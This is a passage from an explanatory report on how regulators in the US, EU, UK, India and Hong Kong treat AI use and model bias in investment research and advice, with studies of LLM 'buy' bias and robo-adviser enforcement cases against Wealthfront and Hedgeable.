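The EU and British regulation may already cover some of these interests. It requires authors to disclose the conflicts of any person or company that works for them under a contract and was involved in producing the recommendation. A supplier whose model drafted the note and chose the rating arguably fits that description. The group would then need to know about any stake the supplier holds in the companies the group covers, and it could use the contract to require the supplier to disclose this.

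### What models learn in training

A model can favour some investments without being paid or instructed to do so. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for recommendations in many invented situations, varying details such as the investor's budget and risk tolerance, and collected about 567,000 responses. Every model allocated more money to Microsoft than to all but at most two other stocks. Qwen-Plus put 31.6% of its recommended stock investments into Apple, compared with roughly 7% for a fund tracking the S&P 500.

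Zhi and colleagues also tried four kinds of prompt to reduce the bias, including one telling the model to be fair. An index of concentration from 0 to 1 fell by only 0.02 on average, from 0.94. The models are now old, but the result suggests that instructing a model to be impartial may not work.

Models may recommend large companies simply because they are reasonable choices for ordinary investors. *Your AI, Not Your View* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tried to rule out that explanation by controlling the evidence. For each of 427 companies in the S&P 500, the researchers gave six models equal amounts of invented good and bad news, with each item implying a 5% rise or fall in share price. The models had to choose "buy" or "sell", and the researchers repeated the question ten times per company.

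The score measures how one-sided the answers were, from 0 for five "buys" and five "sells" to 1 for ten identical answers. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of companies and 0.67 for the smallest. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.4 and 0.5 in most sectors. Choosing each answer by coin flip would give an average score of about 0.25, so GPT-4.1 was less biased than its score suggests.

Lee and colleagues interpret their results as a preference for large companies, but their score counts ten "sells" the same as ten "buys". Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026) used a similar test in *Your AI, On a Dial* but distinguished between the two. Their scores imply that, on balanced evidence, Llama-4-Scout chose "buy" 81% of the time and Qwen3-8B 79%, while Gemma-4-12B and Mistral-24B were close to 50%. The choice of model could therefore affect Northmere's rating before the pipeline reads any filings.

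An overall figure of 50% can hide biases about individual companies, because a lean towards "buy" on one company can cancel a lean towards "sell" on another. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, a 2026 position paper, cites research in which models trained in the United States were too optimistic about Chinese companies compared with other forecasts.

Park and colleagues then changed the lean by adjusting one number inside each model, without changing the prompt. In another test, Qwen3-8B searched companies' earnings calls, chose passages to read and wrote a short investment memo. After the researchers moved its bullish lean to neutral, the emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in its searches, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in the memo. So a biased model can quote real sources accurately and still produce a slanted note, because the bias affects which evidence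 it looks for. A dishonest firm could also adjust the same number to favour "buy", and a record of the prompts would not reveal the change.

Using several models may not cancel the bias. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models gave a "buy" or "sell" call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. Their errors were so similar that the three models were equivalent to only 1.03 independent ones. The majority call was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an estimated 64.9% if their errors had been independent.

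Zhang tested a self-built trading system on a few stocks and excluded "hold" ratings from the count. The unanimous "buys" were right somewhat more often than the stocks rose overall, so they did not reflect optimism alone. But a bank could not treat agreement among the three models as three separate opinions. FINRA's requirement to publish the percentage of "buy" ratings would at least reveal such a one-sided record.

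Clearer evidence may weaken some biases. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models overwhelmingly recommended familiar brands when consumer products were identical, but the preference disappeared once the products differed in quality. Investment evidence is usually less clear, since a real company nearly always has some good news. Lee and colleagues found that models often kept their original view when most, but not all, of the evidence contradicted it, so a bullish model may stay bullish even when most of the news is bad.

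### The proposal to remove conflicts

In July 2023 the SEC voted 3–2 to propose rules on brokers' and advisers' use of predictive analytics and similar technologies (Powell, 2023). The rules would have gone beyond disclosure. Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman, explained in the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that a firm would have to identify conflicts that put its interests ahead of investors', eliminate them or neutralise their effects, and keep records of its compliance.

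If the group's app had ranked a company's shares higher when that company was a banking client, the group would have had to remove or counteract the advantage, not just disclose it to the retired teacher. This approach is attractive for personalised software because she couldn't tell from a general warning whether the conflict had changed the advice she received.

Critics thought the proposal covered far too much. The law firm Willkie noted that "investor interactions" included a broad range of communications and actions. The definition of technology could have covered even a spreadsheet used to forecast returns. Many also objected to abandoning the traditional approach, in which an adviser can often keep a conflict if it discloses it fully and the client consents. Mark Uyeda (2023), a commissioner who voted against the proposal, criticised the idea that a vague reference in a proposal gives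 the public enough notice of a final rule.

The proposal's breadth was a problem because a firm might have dropped a useful tool to avoid the cost of examining it. The proposal could still have missed biases from training, because it defined a conflict as technology taking the firm's interests into account. A model that leans towards "buy" because of its training data may not do that.

The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with others from 2022 and 2023. The withdrawal notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action would start with a new proposal. Existing rules leave a gap for automated advice. Regulation Best Interest requires brokers to reduce conflicts that give an individual employee an incentive to put the firm's interests or their own first, but software is not an employee and has no such incentive.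 Firms can address many of their own conflicts through disclosure alone.

### Can a firm disclose a conflict that nobody intended?

The group can disclose its pipeline's bias if it measures that bias first. Suppose it gives the pipeline 200 invented companies, each with equally strong good and bad news, and gets 140 "buy" and 60 "sell" ratings. It could publish that result next to the Northmere rating, along with the fact that the group earns commissions when clients buy and hopes to work on Northmere's share sale. Readers would then know the direction of the bias and why the group might be content not to correct it.

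Whether the group must disclose this depends on the wording of the rule. The EU and British regulation covers any "circumstance" that could impair objectivity, which easily includes a measured lean towards "buy", even if nobody gains from it. FINRA's general duty applies only if there is a material conflict of interest. A bias that benefits nobody is an error in the method and should be disclosed with the model's other limits. The group's error also favours its business, which makes it much closer to a conflict.

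FINRA's disclosure duty also depends on what the relevant people know or have reason to know. This could discourage testing, because a group that never ran the 200 cases might claim it didn't know about the bias. But Cook notes that Rule 2241 requires firms to identify and manage material conflicts proactively, and published experiments already give firms reason to check. FINRA could state in guidance that this requirement includes testing any model that proposes ratings. Saying that "AI models may be biased" should not count as adequate disclosure, because it doesn't tell the reader whether the bias favours "buy" or "sell", or how large it is.

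The firm should also record how it chose its model. If the group tries three models and keeps the most bullish one because its sales staff like the results, the group's interest has shaped the research, even though nobody instructed the software to favour "buy". A record of the alternatives, their test results and the reason for the choice would let an examiner see this.

Correcting the bias, where the group can, is better than disclosing it. The adjustment that Park and colleagues used requires access to the model's internal workings, which a bank that rents a model usually lacks. The adjustment also changed about a third of Llama-4-Scout's decisions, so the group would have to test the corrected model again. Instructions are easier to change but less reliable. When Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade other models' answers, asking for fair ratings removed the bias from Anthropic's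 agent but not from OpenAI's.

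## Must the reader be told that AI was used?

Whether a bank must tell readers that AI wrote a research note depends on the country. India requires research analysts and advisers to tell clients the extent of their AI use. Regulators in the United States and the United Kingdom have no equivalent rule and rely on general duties. The European Union has guidance for retail services and a labelling law with a large exception. Hong Kong puts more weight on checking AI text than on labelling it.

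### When AI use is a material fact in American law

No SEC or FINRA rule specifically requires an analyst, broker or adviser to disclose that AI helped write a report, so any duty to do so has to come from a more general rule. Analyst certification concerns the analyst's views, Rule 2241 concerns the firm's interests and valuation methods, and the Form ADV brochure has no item on AI.

The most important general rule for advisers is their fiduciary duty. The SEC's *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*, which is about voting clients' shares, restates that advisers must fully and fairly disclose all material facts relating to the advisory relationship. American courts generally treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

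An adviser who uses AI to correct the spelling in letters to the retired teacher has nothing to disclose, because the corrections could not affect her decisions. If a model chooses her investments and nobody reviews them, the adviser would struggle to call that unimportant, especially if she pays for a person's judgement. The difficult cases are in between. Suppose a model cuts 2,000 funds to a shortlist of ten and the adviser picks three. A person made the final choice, but the model rejected 99.5% of the funds before the adviser looked at any.

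An adviser can also mislead clients by leaving old text in place. A brochure's statement that "our analysts study every company we recommend" becomes false once a model does that work instead. This is the reverse of AI-washing, because the firm exaggerates the role of its staff rather than its use of AI. Brokers face similar questions because Regulation Best Interest requires them to disclose to retail customers material facts about the scope and terms of the relationship.

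Readers of published research can learn indirectly about AI use from the analyst certification. If a named analyst certifies the Northmere note, readers can infer that the analyst holds the views in it, but not that the analyst wrote it. If the firm instead certifies that the note accurately reflects the firm's model, as the SEC has allowed since 2003, readers learn that a model produced the conclusion. American law therefore comes closest to requiring an AI label when a report has no human author.

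Utah law requires people in state-licensed occupations to disclose their use of generative AI in high-risk interactions, which can include personalised financial advice. This could affect some advisers in Utah, but it covers dealings with a client, not a research note sent to thousands of readers.

### What SEC examiners look for

SEC examiners inspect firms and can refer what they find to the enforcement staff, so their published priorities influence what firms disclose. The fiscal 2026 priorities included automated tools. According to the National Law Review, examiners would consider whether advisers described their technology fairly and accurately, and whether their operations matched what they had told investors. They would also consider whether the resulting decisions suited investors' profiles and whether firms' controls kept their advice within the rules.

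The tests of accuracy and consistency apply to what a firm chooses to disclose, so a firm that describes its AI in detail gives examiners more statements to check than one that barely mentions it. This gives firms a reason to keep their disclosures vague, unless the silence would itself be misleading.

The SEC (2026) announced its exam priorities for fiscal 2027 on 23 October. They include "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order tells federal agencies to use for AI. The order does not bind advisers, and a brochure in plain English should still call the technology AI. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, cites the law firm MoFo's view that the emphasis has moved since the previous year from what firms claim about their use of AI towards how they protect themselves against AI-enabled threats, such as a faked voicemail from the chief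 executive.

This change of emphasis does not relax any disclosure duty. The SEC says its list of priorities is not exhaustive, and examiners can still compare a firm's brochure with what the firm does. They may also get better at this, because they plan to use AI themselves. Hunter quotes another law firm, Proskauer, which expects that examiners with these tools "may simply find more".

A separate SEC rule requires advisers to have written policies reasonably designed to prevent violations. Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* advises firms to expect examiners to ask about their AI use and policies, and to start by identifying where they use AI or intend to. Firms also need this inventory for disclosure, because they can't decide which uses are material until they know where their staff use models.

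In October 2026, the SEC's Brian Daly told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). This is consistent with his February speech, which announced no new rules. Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue* reports that Daly called the industry's adoption of AI "uneven and often tentative".

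The advice is partly sound, because fiduciary duty already applies and an adviser could not defend an omission by saying that guidance was coming. But it leaves each firm to decide what is material. Two advisers could use the same software to produce the same shortlist of ten funds, and only one might tell its clients. SEC staff could reduce this inconsistency without a new rule by publishing a few worked examples.

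The SEC also scheduled a roundtable for 9 November on AI and machine-readable data. According to *SEC And AI* (Alois, 2026), the programme covered how market participants use these technologies, their risks and costs, and how the SEC could support them further.

### ESMA expects firms to explain the role of AI

In the EU, ESMA's *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) calls on investment firms to be "transparent on the role of AI in investment decision-making processes" when they serve retail clients. Firms that use chatbots or similar AI systems with clients should tell them so during the interaction. Whatever a firm tells clients about its AI tools must be clear, fair and not misleading.

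To disclose the "role" of AI, a firm has to explain what the AI does as well as state that the firm uses it. The retired teacher would learn much more from "a model compares your answers with 40 funds and proposes three, and an adviser approves or changes the proposal" than from "we use artificial intelligence to improve our services".

ESMA lists emails, client letters and social media posts among the documents that AI might help draft, but its general call for transparency is about investment decisions. A reasonable reading is that a firm can use AI to polish a letter without saying so, but should tell the client if AI helped choose the fund the letter recommends.

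The statement also covers employees who use public tools such as ChatGPT without senior management's knowledge. Such use is a practical problem for any disclosure rule, because the brokerage group could state in good faith that it does not use AI for Northmere while an analyst pastes the annual report into a chatbot at home. ESMA expects firms to control this use and to keep records of the data sources, algorithms, decision-making processes and later modifications. Without such records, neither the firm nor a regulator could check whether a disclosure was true.

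ESMA described its statement as initial guidance on existing MiFID II duties, so it created no new labelling law. The statement deals with retail services, so it gives a pension fund that receives the Northmere note no equivalent assurance that the group will explain what the model did. ESMA and the national authorities committed to keep monitoring firms' use of AI and to consider whether they needed to do more.

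### Article 50 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which applies across industries, does require disclosure for some text. Under Article 50, an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if it publishes the text "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

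Article 50 also requires suppliers of AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to give suppliers until 2 December 2026 to do this for systems already on the market. That extension does not cover the publisher's duty to tell readers.

It is unclear whether the publisher's duty covers the Northmere note, because Article 50 neither mentions financial research nor defines "matters of public interest". If the group sends the note only to its customers, it can argue that it is not informing the public. If it posts the note on an open website, it can still argue that one pump maker's prospects interest investors more than the public. That argument would be much weaker for a note warning that a large bank might fail, since depositors and taxpayers would want to know too.

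Even if the duty applies, most banks can avoid the label. Article 50 exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. If an analyst read the Northmere note and the group accepted editorial responsibility, the group would not have to tell readers that a model had written all four pages and chosen the "buy" rating.

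The exception makes sense for a newspaper, because an editor who checks an article and takes responsibility for it gives readers much of the protection they want, whatever software produced the first draft. The exception works less well for investment research, because a careful edit can leave the important judgements unexamined. A reviewer might correct every fact in the Northmere note and still accept the model's multiple of 20 without asking whether 16 would be more reasonable. Article 50 also sets no minimum for the review, and FINRA's filing figures show how often faults remain after human approval.

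An early draft of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice on labelling included record-keeping rules meant to make the exception harder to abuse. Organisations that relied on the exception would have had to record who held editorial responsibility, how they reviewed the text and when they approved it. These records would help an investigator, but readers would not see them.

The hobbyist who runs DSA might also be exempt from labelling. The Act's definition of a user excludes people whose activity is personal and non-professional. Someone who charges $10 a month would find it hard to claim that exemption, but could avoid the label by reading each report and taking editorial responsibility for it. The label is therefore most likely to appear on public websites that publish unchecked financial text. Readers of those sites probably need it most, but unsupervised sites are also the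 least likely to comply.

Article 50 separately requires suppliers to design chatbots and other systems that interact directly with people so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. If the teacher asks the group's app about Northmere and a model replies under the name "Anna", the app should make clear that Anna is software. Human review of the underlying research would not remove this duty.

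### The British reliance on general standards

The FCA has no rule that specifically requires firms to disclose AI use in research or advice. It expects them to apply existing standards, which require communications to be clear, fair and not misleading. For retail business, the Consumer Duty also requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes and to help customers make informed decisions.

These standards can sometimes require disclosure. If the group's London website invites customers to "ask our experts" and a language model answers, the invitation is misleading. Not mentioning the AI is unlikely to mislead anyone when a model only summarises a public document and an adviser checks the summary. The Consumer Duty could also require firms to explain AI's role when customers need to know it to judge how far to rely on a recommendation.

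The FCA has promised to publish examples of good and poor practice in the use of AI. These would be especially helpful for cases where firms could reasonably disagree, such as a note that a model drafted and an analyst heavily revised. Outdated examples are also less of a problem than outdated rules, because the FCA can add new examples as the technology changes. But a firm may follow an example mechanically even when its own system works differently.

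Oddly, the FCA wants disclaimers from the providers of general-purpose chatbots, which it considers unregulated, but has no equally specific labelling requirement for the firms it does regulate. One justification is that customers of an authorised firm have other protections, including the firm's accountability for its advice. But those protections mainly help after something has gone wrong, while a label can help customers decide whether to rely on the advice.

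### India's duty to disclose the extent of AI use

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), imposes a much broader duty. Research analysts and investment advisers must disclose the extent to which they use AI tools in their services, according to Fox Mandal's *RAs And IAs To Take On Additional Responsibilities*. Under SEBI's guidelines of 8 January 2025, analysts must disclose this with the terms and conditions of the research service, and advisers must do so when entering into the advisory agreement.

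The rule applies even if the use of AI is immaterial or a person reviews the output. An Indian analyst who publishes a version of the Northmere note must therefore disclose the use of AI even after editing the model's draft. The client must also consent to the terms and conditions of a research service, so they can object before paying, though in practice the choice may be to accept AI or find another analyst.

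Telling clients at the start may not show them where AI was used in later research. A client may learn in January that the firm uses AI "extensively for drafting and data analysis", then receive 200 notes during the year without knowing which ratings came from a model. Someone who isn't a client and finds a note on social media may never see the terms. The word "extent" also allows disclosures as different as "moderate use" and a detailed account of each step in the pipeline.

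In addition to requiring disclosure, SEBI makes analysts who use AI to serve clients "solely responsible" for research based on its output, the security and integrity of client data, and compliance with the law (*Regulation 24*, 2014, as amended in December 2024). This applies "irrespective of the scale and scenario of adoption", so analysts are responsible whether they use a model for one paragraph or a whole report.

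The Indian rule of sole responsibility is a valuable addition to a label. Without it, a firm might write "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the Northmere note and assume that the warning shifts the risk to the reader. Under the rule, the firm can warn readers about errors but still has to answer for them. This is demanding for a small analyst who rents a model from a large technology company and cannot inspect it. But the analyst, not the client, chose to use the model and charge for the result.

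*Assigning responsibility for the use of artificial intelligence tools*, SEBI's December 2024 memorandum to its board, explains the reasoning behind a parallel proposal for stock exchanges, brokers and other regulated firms. SEBI had collected reports on AI use since 2019 and concluded that AI had become increasingly important in investor-facing services. It expected firms to deploy AI more carefully if they were made responsible for it. The proposal covered both tools that firms built and tools they bought. The published memorandum omits the responses to SEBI's consultation and SEBI's analysis of them, so outsiders can't judge how well SEBI answered objections.

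SEBI consulted in June 2025 on wider guidelines for AI in the securities markets. The proposals included disclosure to clients of the purpose, risks, limitations and accuracy of any model that directly affects them. This would tell clients more than the extent of use alone, because they could also learn how well the model works.

### Hong Kong puts the check before the label

Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission issued a circular on generative AI language models on 12 November 2024. Under the circular, using such a model to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research counts as high-risk. The classification depends on the task, so it covers both the published Northmere note and a personal message to the teacher.

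For high-risk uses, the Commission expects firms to validate the model, monitor its performance and test whether small edits to the prompt change the output. It also expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. If clients use the model directly, the firm should tell them prominently that they are interacting with AI and that its answers may be inaccurate.

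The prompt test can reveal faults that an AI label would not fix. If the pipeline rates Northmere "buy" when asked for "a recommendation" but "hold" when asked for "a balanced recommendation", the firm needs to fix the pipeline. The human check would be impractical for the 10,000 tailored versions of the note. It may also miss a poor judgement, because a multiple of 20 is an assumption that the reviewer cannot check against a source.

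### The same note in five places

The table shows how these approaches would probably apply to a Northmere note that a model drafted and rated and an analyst then reviewed.

| Place | Source of any duty to disclose AI use | Would the reader see an AI label? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | General duties on material facts and misleading statements | Probably not, unless leaving AI out misleads readers |
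| European Union | ESMA's guidance for retail services; Article 50 for some public text | Probably not, if the group holds editorial responsibility |
| United Kingdom | Fair communication and the Consumer Duty | Probably not, unless leaving AI out misleads readers |
| India | Specific duty to disclose the extent of AI use | Clients would see it in the service terms, but not necessarily in the note |
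| Hong Kong | Circular on generative AI language models | Clearly in a chatbot; less clearly in a published note |

If nobody reviewed the note, the answers would change most in the EU, where the group would lose the Article 50 exception, and in Hong Kong, where it would not meet the expectation that a human checks the note. In India, the basic duty would stay the same.

### The case for telling readers

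People may care who or what is advising them even if the advice is equally good. The retired teacher might want to discuss a tenth of her savings with a person, or might prefer software because she finds it less intimidating. She can act on either preference only if she knows which one is advising her. This argument from informed choice is strongest for personal advice, where the client pays for a relationship as well as a recommendation. A pension fund reading a published note probably cares more about whether it is accurate than about who or what wrote it.

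A label can also help readers decide what to check. Language models sometimes put real numbers in the wrong place, so a reader who knows that a model extracted Northmere's earnings can compare the $2.60 forecast with the company's past results before worrying about the writing. Researchers use the term "calibrated trust" for relying on a system about as much as its performance justifies. A label can contribute to this only if the reader also knows something about how the system performs.

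Disclosure also helps people who read several reports. Suppose a pension fund buys research notes on Northmere from three brokers, and all three recommend buying. The fund may count these as three independent opinions, but if the brokers all used language models, the notes may share the same mistake, as Zhang's experiment suggests. A statement that "AI was used" would not be enough, because the fund would need to know which model each broker used and what the model was used to decide.

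The same problem can arise inside a pipeline, because some of the news it collects may come from another pipeline's report. A machine-readable label would help the group avoid treating a machine's opinion on Northmere as fresh evidence. This is a good reason to use such labels even if few human readers notice them.

### The case against

Readers cannot judge the quality of a report from an AI label. The AI agents that Haque and colleagues tested were worse than professionals at some tasks and better at others. A reader who discounted a whole report because it was labelled "written by AI" would have discounted some of its better parts. Someone who took the label as a sign of sophisticated analysis could trust the weaker parts too much. The experiments discussed below test whether people commonly react to AI labels in these ways.

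Firms also have an incentive to turn the disclosure into boilerplate. A compliance department that fears missing one use of AI can add "this document may have been prepared with the assistance of artificial intelligence" to everything the firm publishes. The sentence would protect the firm against a charge of concealment, but readers would soon learn to skip it. Those who did read it couldn't tell whether a model wrote the whole note or software only corrected the punctuation.

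That problem grows as AI spreads through ordinary office software. A universal label can convey little, as an invented example shows. Suppose the brokerage group publishes 1,000 notes a year and uses AI in 950 of them, mostly for transcription, searching or grammar. In 100 of the 950, a model chooses the rating. Serious errors occur in 10% of those 100 notes and in 2% of the rest.

| Label | Notes with the label | Serious errors with the label | Serious errors without it |
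|---|---|---|---|
| "AI was used" | 950 | 27 (2.8%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |
| "A model chose the rating" | 100 | 10 (10%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |

The broad label is accurate in every case but barely separates the riskier notes from the others. The narrow label identifies a group with five times the error rate. If the model made fewer errors than the analysts, the notes with the narrow label would have the lower error rate, and that label would still be more informative than the broad one.

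Honest firms may also lose business if customers distrust the label and competitors conceal their use of AI. Readers usually can't tell from the text whether AI was used, so a regulator would need logs, drafts and interviews to catch undisclosed use. This supports requiring the records ESMA asks for first and the label later, because without those records a label rule mainly burdens firms that were already willing to comply.

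### What should trigger a disclosure

These objections are strong against a general "AI was used" label, but much weaker against disclosing the decisions that a model made. A workable rule for research could require disclosure when a model chose or substantially influenced the rating, the price target or a key assumption, or when the firm published the text without human review. Using AI for spelling, transcription or searches would not require disclosure unless it replaced a judgement that readers would expect a person to make. For personal advice, the rule should also cover a model that selects the investments a human adviser considers, as with the shortlist of ten funds.

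The Northmere disclosure could then be short: "A language model proposed the multiple of 20 and the 'buy' rating. An analyst compared the multiple with those of six competitors and kept both." This belongs next to the rating, and the model's name and test results belong in the fuller method disclosure. Clients could still receive a general explanation at the start of the relationship, as in India, but it would not replace the disclosure in the note.

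A rule that requires disclosure when AI influenced an analyst would lead to disputes. If a model generates a figure of 20 and the analyst later arrives at the same number, the analyst may sincerely deny that the model mattered. Firms could avoid many of these disputes by disclosing whenever the model produced the figure first, which they can check in a log.

Human review should not cancel this disclosure, even though it does under Article 50. If it did, the group could remove the label by having someone click "approve", without changing anything else. It would be better to disclose the model's role and describe what the reviewer did. "An analyst reviewed this note" could mean two minutes of skimming, whereas "an analyst checked all 30 figures against the filings and reduced the model's multiple from 22 to 20" is a claim an examiner can test.

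## What did robo-advisers teach the regulators?

Robo-advisers forced regulators to decide what firms should disclose about automated advice, years before language models could write a research note. Two lessons apply directly to language models. A firm is responsible for its software, and it must describe that software accurately. But a firm can usually write down all of a robo-adviser's rules, which nobody can do for a language model.

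Suppose the retired teacher invests $200,000 with a simple robo-adviser. She fills in an online questionnaire, and the software subtracts her age, 67, from 100 to get 33. It puts 33% of her money in a share fund and the rest in a bond fund. Whenever the share fund drifts more than five percentage points from 33% of her money, the software trades to restore the balance. This is called rebalancing. Real robo-advisers ask more questions and use more funds, but many work on the same principle.

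### What SEC staff suggested in 2017

In February 2017, SEC staff published guidance for robo-advisers, reproduced in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017). The staff reasoned that a client who never speaks to a person may have only the firm's online disclosures to rely on. The guidance makes suggestions, although the underlying duty to disclose all material facts is binding.

The staff suggested that a firm state that an algorithm manages the account and describe what the algorithm does, which the teacher's robo-adviser could do in two sentences. They also suggested that the firm consider describing the algorithm's assumptions and limitations. The main assumption in the teacher's case is that age alone determines how much risk a person should take, so the software doesn't account for her pension or her debts.

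Another item covers the risks of using an algorithm at all, such as rebalancing without regard to market conditions. If shares fell by 30%, the teacher's share fund would drop from $66,000 to $46,200, or about 26% of her portfolio. The software would then sell bonds to buy roughly $13,300 of shares during the crash. That may be sensible, but she might not expect it.

The staff also suggested that the firm describe when it might override the algorithm, for example by halting trading in stressed markets. Without that description, the teacher would know the normal rules but not when the firm might suspend them. An override could spare her a loss or make her miss a recovery.

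The staff's example of a disclosure about human involvement was that employees oversee the algorithm but may not monitor each client's account. This is more useful than a promise of "expert oversight" because the teacher learns that her own portfolio may go unwatched.

A firm should also describe any outside company's role in developing, managing or owning the algorithm, including any conflicts of interest. The staff gave the example of a supplier that offers its algorithm at a discount, while the algorithm directs clients into products that earn the supplier a fee.

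The remaining items cover direct and indirect costs, how the software uses a client's answers, and how the client should update them. The staff warned firms that ignore taxes or debts not to imply that they offer a complete financial plan. They also suggested putting key disclosures before sign-up, emphasising them with features such as pop-up boxes, and adapting them for phones.

The guidance covered more than disclosure. Some questionnaires asked for little more than age, income and goals, and gave clients no way to explain their answers. The staff suggested alerting clients to inconsistent answers, such as wanting both to avoid all losses and to earn the highest possible return. If a client chose a portfolio the software had not recommended, the firm should consider explaining why another might suit them better.

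The guidance ended with compliance procedures that later enforcement cases showed to be important. It said firms should consider testing their code before and after launch, checking that it performs as they say it does, overseeing outside developers, and telling clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

### Responsibility stays with the firm in Europe

Under Article 54(1) of Delegated Regulation 2017/565, a binding EU rule that fills in the details of MiFID II, a firm that gives personal advice or manages portfolios must check that the advice fits the client's knowledge, finances and goals. Using an automated or semi-automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this suitability assessment.

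The wording is broad enough to cover both a language model and an adviser who uses software for part of the work. If the brokerage group's app told the teacher to put half her savings into Northmere, the group could not defend itself by blaming the model or its supplier. But the article covers only personal advice and portfolio management, so it does not settle who is responsible for the published Northmere note.

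ESMA's revised guidelines on suitability, which took effect in October 2023, include disclosures much like those in the American guidance. Firms should explain the exact extent of human involvement and whether the client can ask to speak to a person. They should also explain that the client's answers to the questionnaire directly affect the advice, and whether the advice is based on anything else.

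Beyond disclosure, the guidelines state that firms should document the purpose, scope and design of their algorithms, including decision rules where relevant, and keep records of changes. Firms should also have a way to detect errors and suspend the advice if an error is likely to make it unsuitable. The teacher's robo-adviser could meet the documentation standard on one page. A firm using a language model could document its prompts and software, but not the rule by which the model turns her answers into advice, because no such rule exists in readable form.

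### What inspectors found

In May 2018, the FCA published the results of two reviews, one of online services that manage customers' portfolios automatically and one of firms that give one-off automated advice. The FCA's *Automated investment services* describes the advice firms as early entrants to a developing market, so the findings may not represent the more mature firms that came later.

Regulation Tomorrow (2018) reports that most of the portfolio services had unclear disclosures about what they offered and charged. Some did not make clear whether they were giving advice or whether they could trade without asking the customer. Some compared their fees with competitors' in potentially misleading ways. The complexity of the algorithms did not excuse these problems, because a firm can state such basic facts without explaining any mathematics.

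The FCA also found problems with firms' suitability assessments, treatment of vulnerable customers and governance. In *FCA slams automated investment providers*, Ellis quotes the FCA's view that automated services must "meet the same regulatory standards" as traditional ones. Even with human advisers, responsibility was sometimes unclear, because some adviser networks had not settled which duties belonged to the adviser and which to the network. According to Latham & Watkins (2018), many firms had to make significant changes to their disclosures and suitability processes after feedback from the FCA.

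American examiners reported similar problems in November 2021, more than four years after the SEC staff's guidance. Nearly all the advisers they examined received a deficiency letter, which lists faults for the firm to correct, according to Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021). Such letters can cover minor faults, so receiving one does not mean that a firm harmed its clients.

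Some of the faults were serious, however. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Spotlight on Robo-Advisers* (2021) reports that firms had failed to check whether their algorithms performed as intended and whether rebalancing took place as disclosed. A client might read an accurate description of the intended design and still not know what the software was doing to her account. InvestmentNews' *SEC warns of widespread issues with robo-advice* (2021) calls the questionnaires another major concern. Better disclosure can't fix bad questions, because software that has only a client's age and income can follow its rules perfectly and still give unsuitable advice.

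### Wealthfront's promise about every account

The SEC (2018) announced its first two enforcement actions against robo-advisers on 21 December 2018. One was against Wealthfront, a Californian firm that managed more than $11 billion.

The case concerned tax-loss harvesting, in which an investor sells a holding at a loss to reduce a tax bill and often buys something similar to stay invested. If the teacher bought a fund for $10,000 and sold it for $8,000, she could use the $2,000 loss to offset gains elsewhere. But if she bought the same fund again within 30 days, the sale would generally be a "wash sale", and she could not use the loss that year.

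According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Wealthfront Advisers, LLC* (2018), the firm published a paper stating that it monitored all of a client's accounts to avoid any transaction that might trigger a wash sale. The paper included this statement from October 2012 to mid-May 2016, when nobody had programmed the software to do this monitoring. Rebalancing or a client's own instructions could trigger wash sales, which occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in the programme.

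The financial effect was much smaller than that percentage suggests. Wash sales made up about 2.3% of the tax losses harvested from 2014 to 2016, and clients could often use the losses from them in a later year. But Wealthfront had promised to watch for all wash sales, whereas a promise to try to limit them might have been true.

The SEC also found that Wealthfront had reposted praise on Twitter from employees, investors and clients who stood to gain from new sign-ups, without disclosing their interests. The firm had paid bloggers about $97,000 for referrals without following the required procedures. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty and had to send every client a copy of the order.

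### Hedgeable's selected accounts

The other case concerned Hedgeable, a much smaller New York firm that managed about $81 million. It published a "Robo-Index" comparing its clients' returns with those of two competitors in 2014 and 2015. The index showed a gain of 4.2% a year for Hedgeable's clients and a loss of 0.53% a year for the competitors.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) found several faults in how Hedgeable compared its returns with those of competitors. Hedgeable counted only 22 of its own accounts for 2014 and 38 for 2015, and left out 1,104. It estimated the competitors' returns by starting to open accounts on their websites and reconstructing their models, which it got partly wrong. It also presented two-year total returns as annual returns. Even by its own method, the annual returns were 2.07% for Hedgeable and -0.266% for the competitors.

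Hedgeable disclosed that it counted only accounts that had stayed invested for a full calendar year, but not that this excluded more than 96% of its clients, or that clients who stayed were likely to have had better returns. Describing the method accurately was therefore not enough, because readers couldn't work out its effect.

A firm could make the same mistake when reporting tests of a language model. If the brokerage group tested its pipeline on 1,000 past notes but reported accuracy only for the 38 that passed every formatting check, it could mislead readers even if it described the selection truthfully. It would also need to keep the results for the other 962. Hedgeable could not produce records to support its figures and paid an $80,000 penalty.

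### Schwab's reason for holding cash

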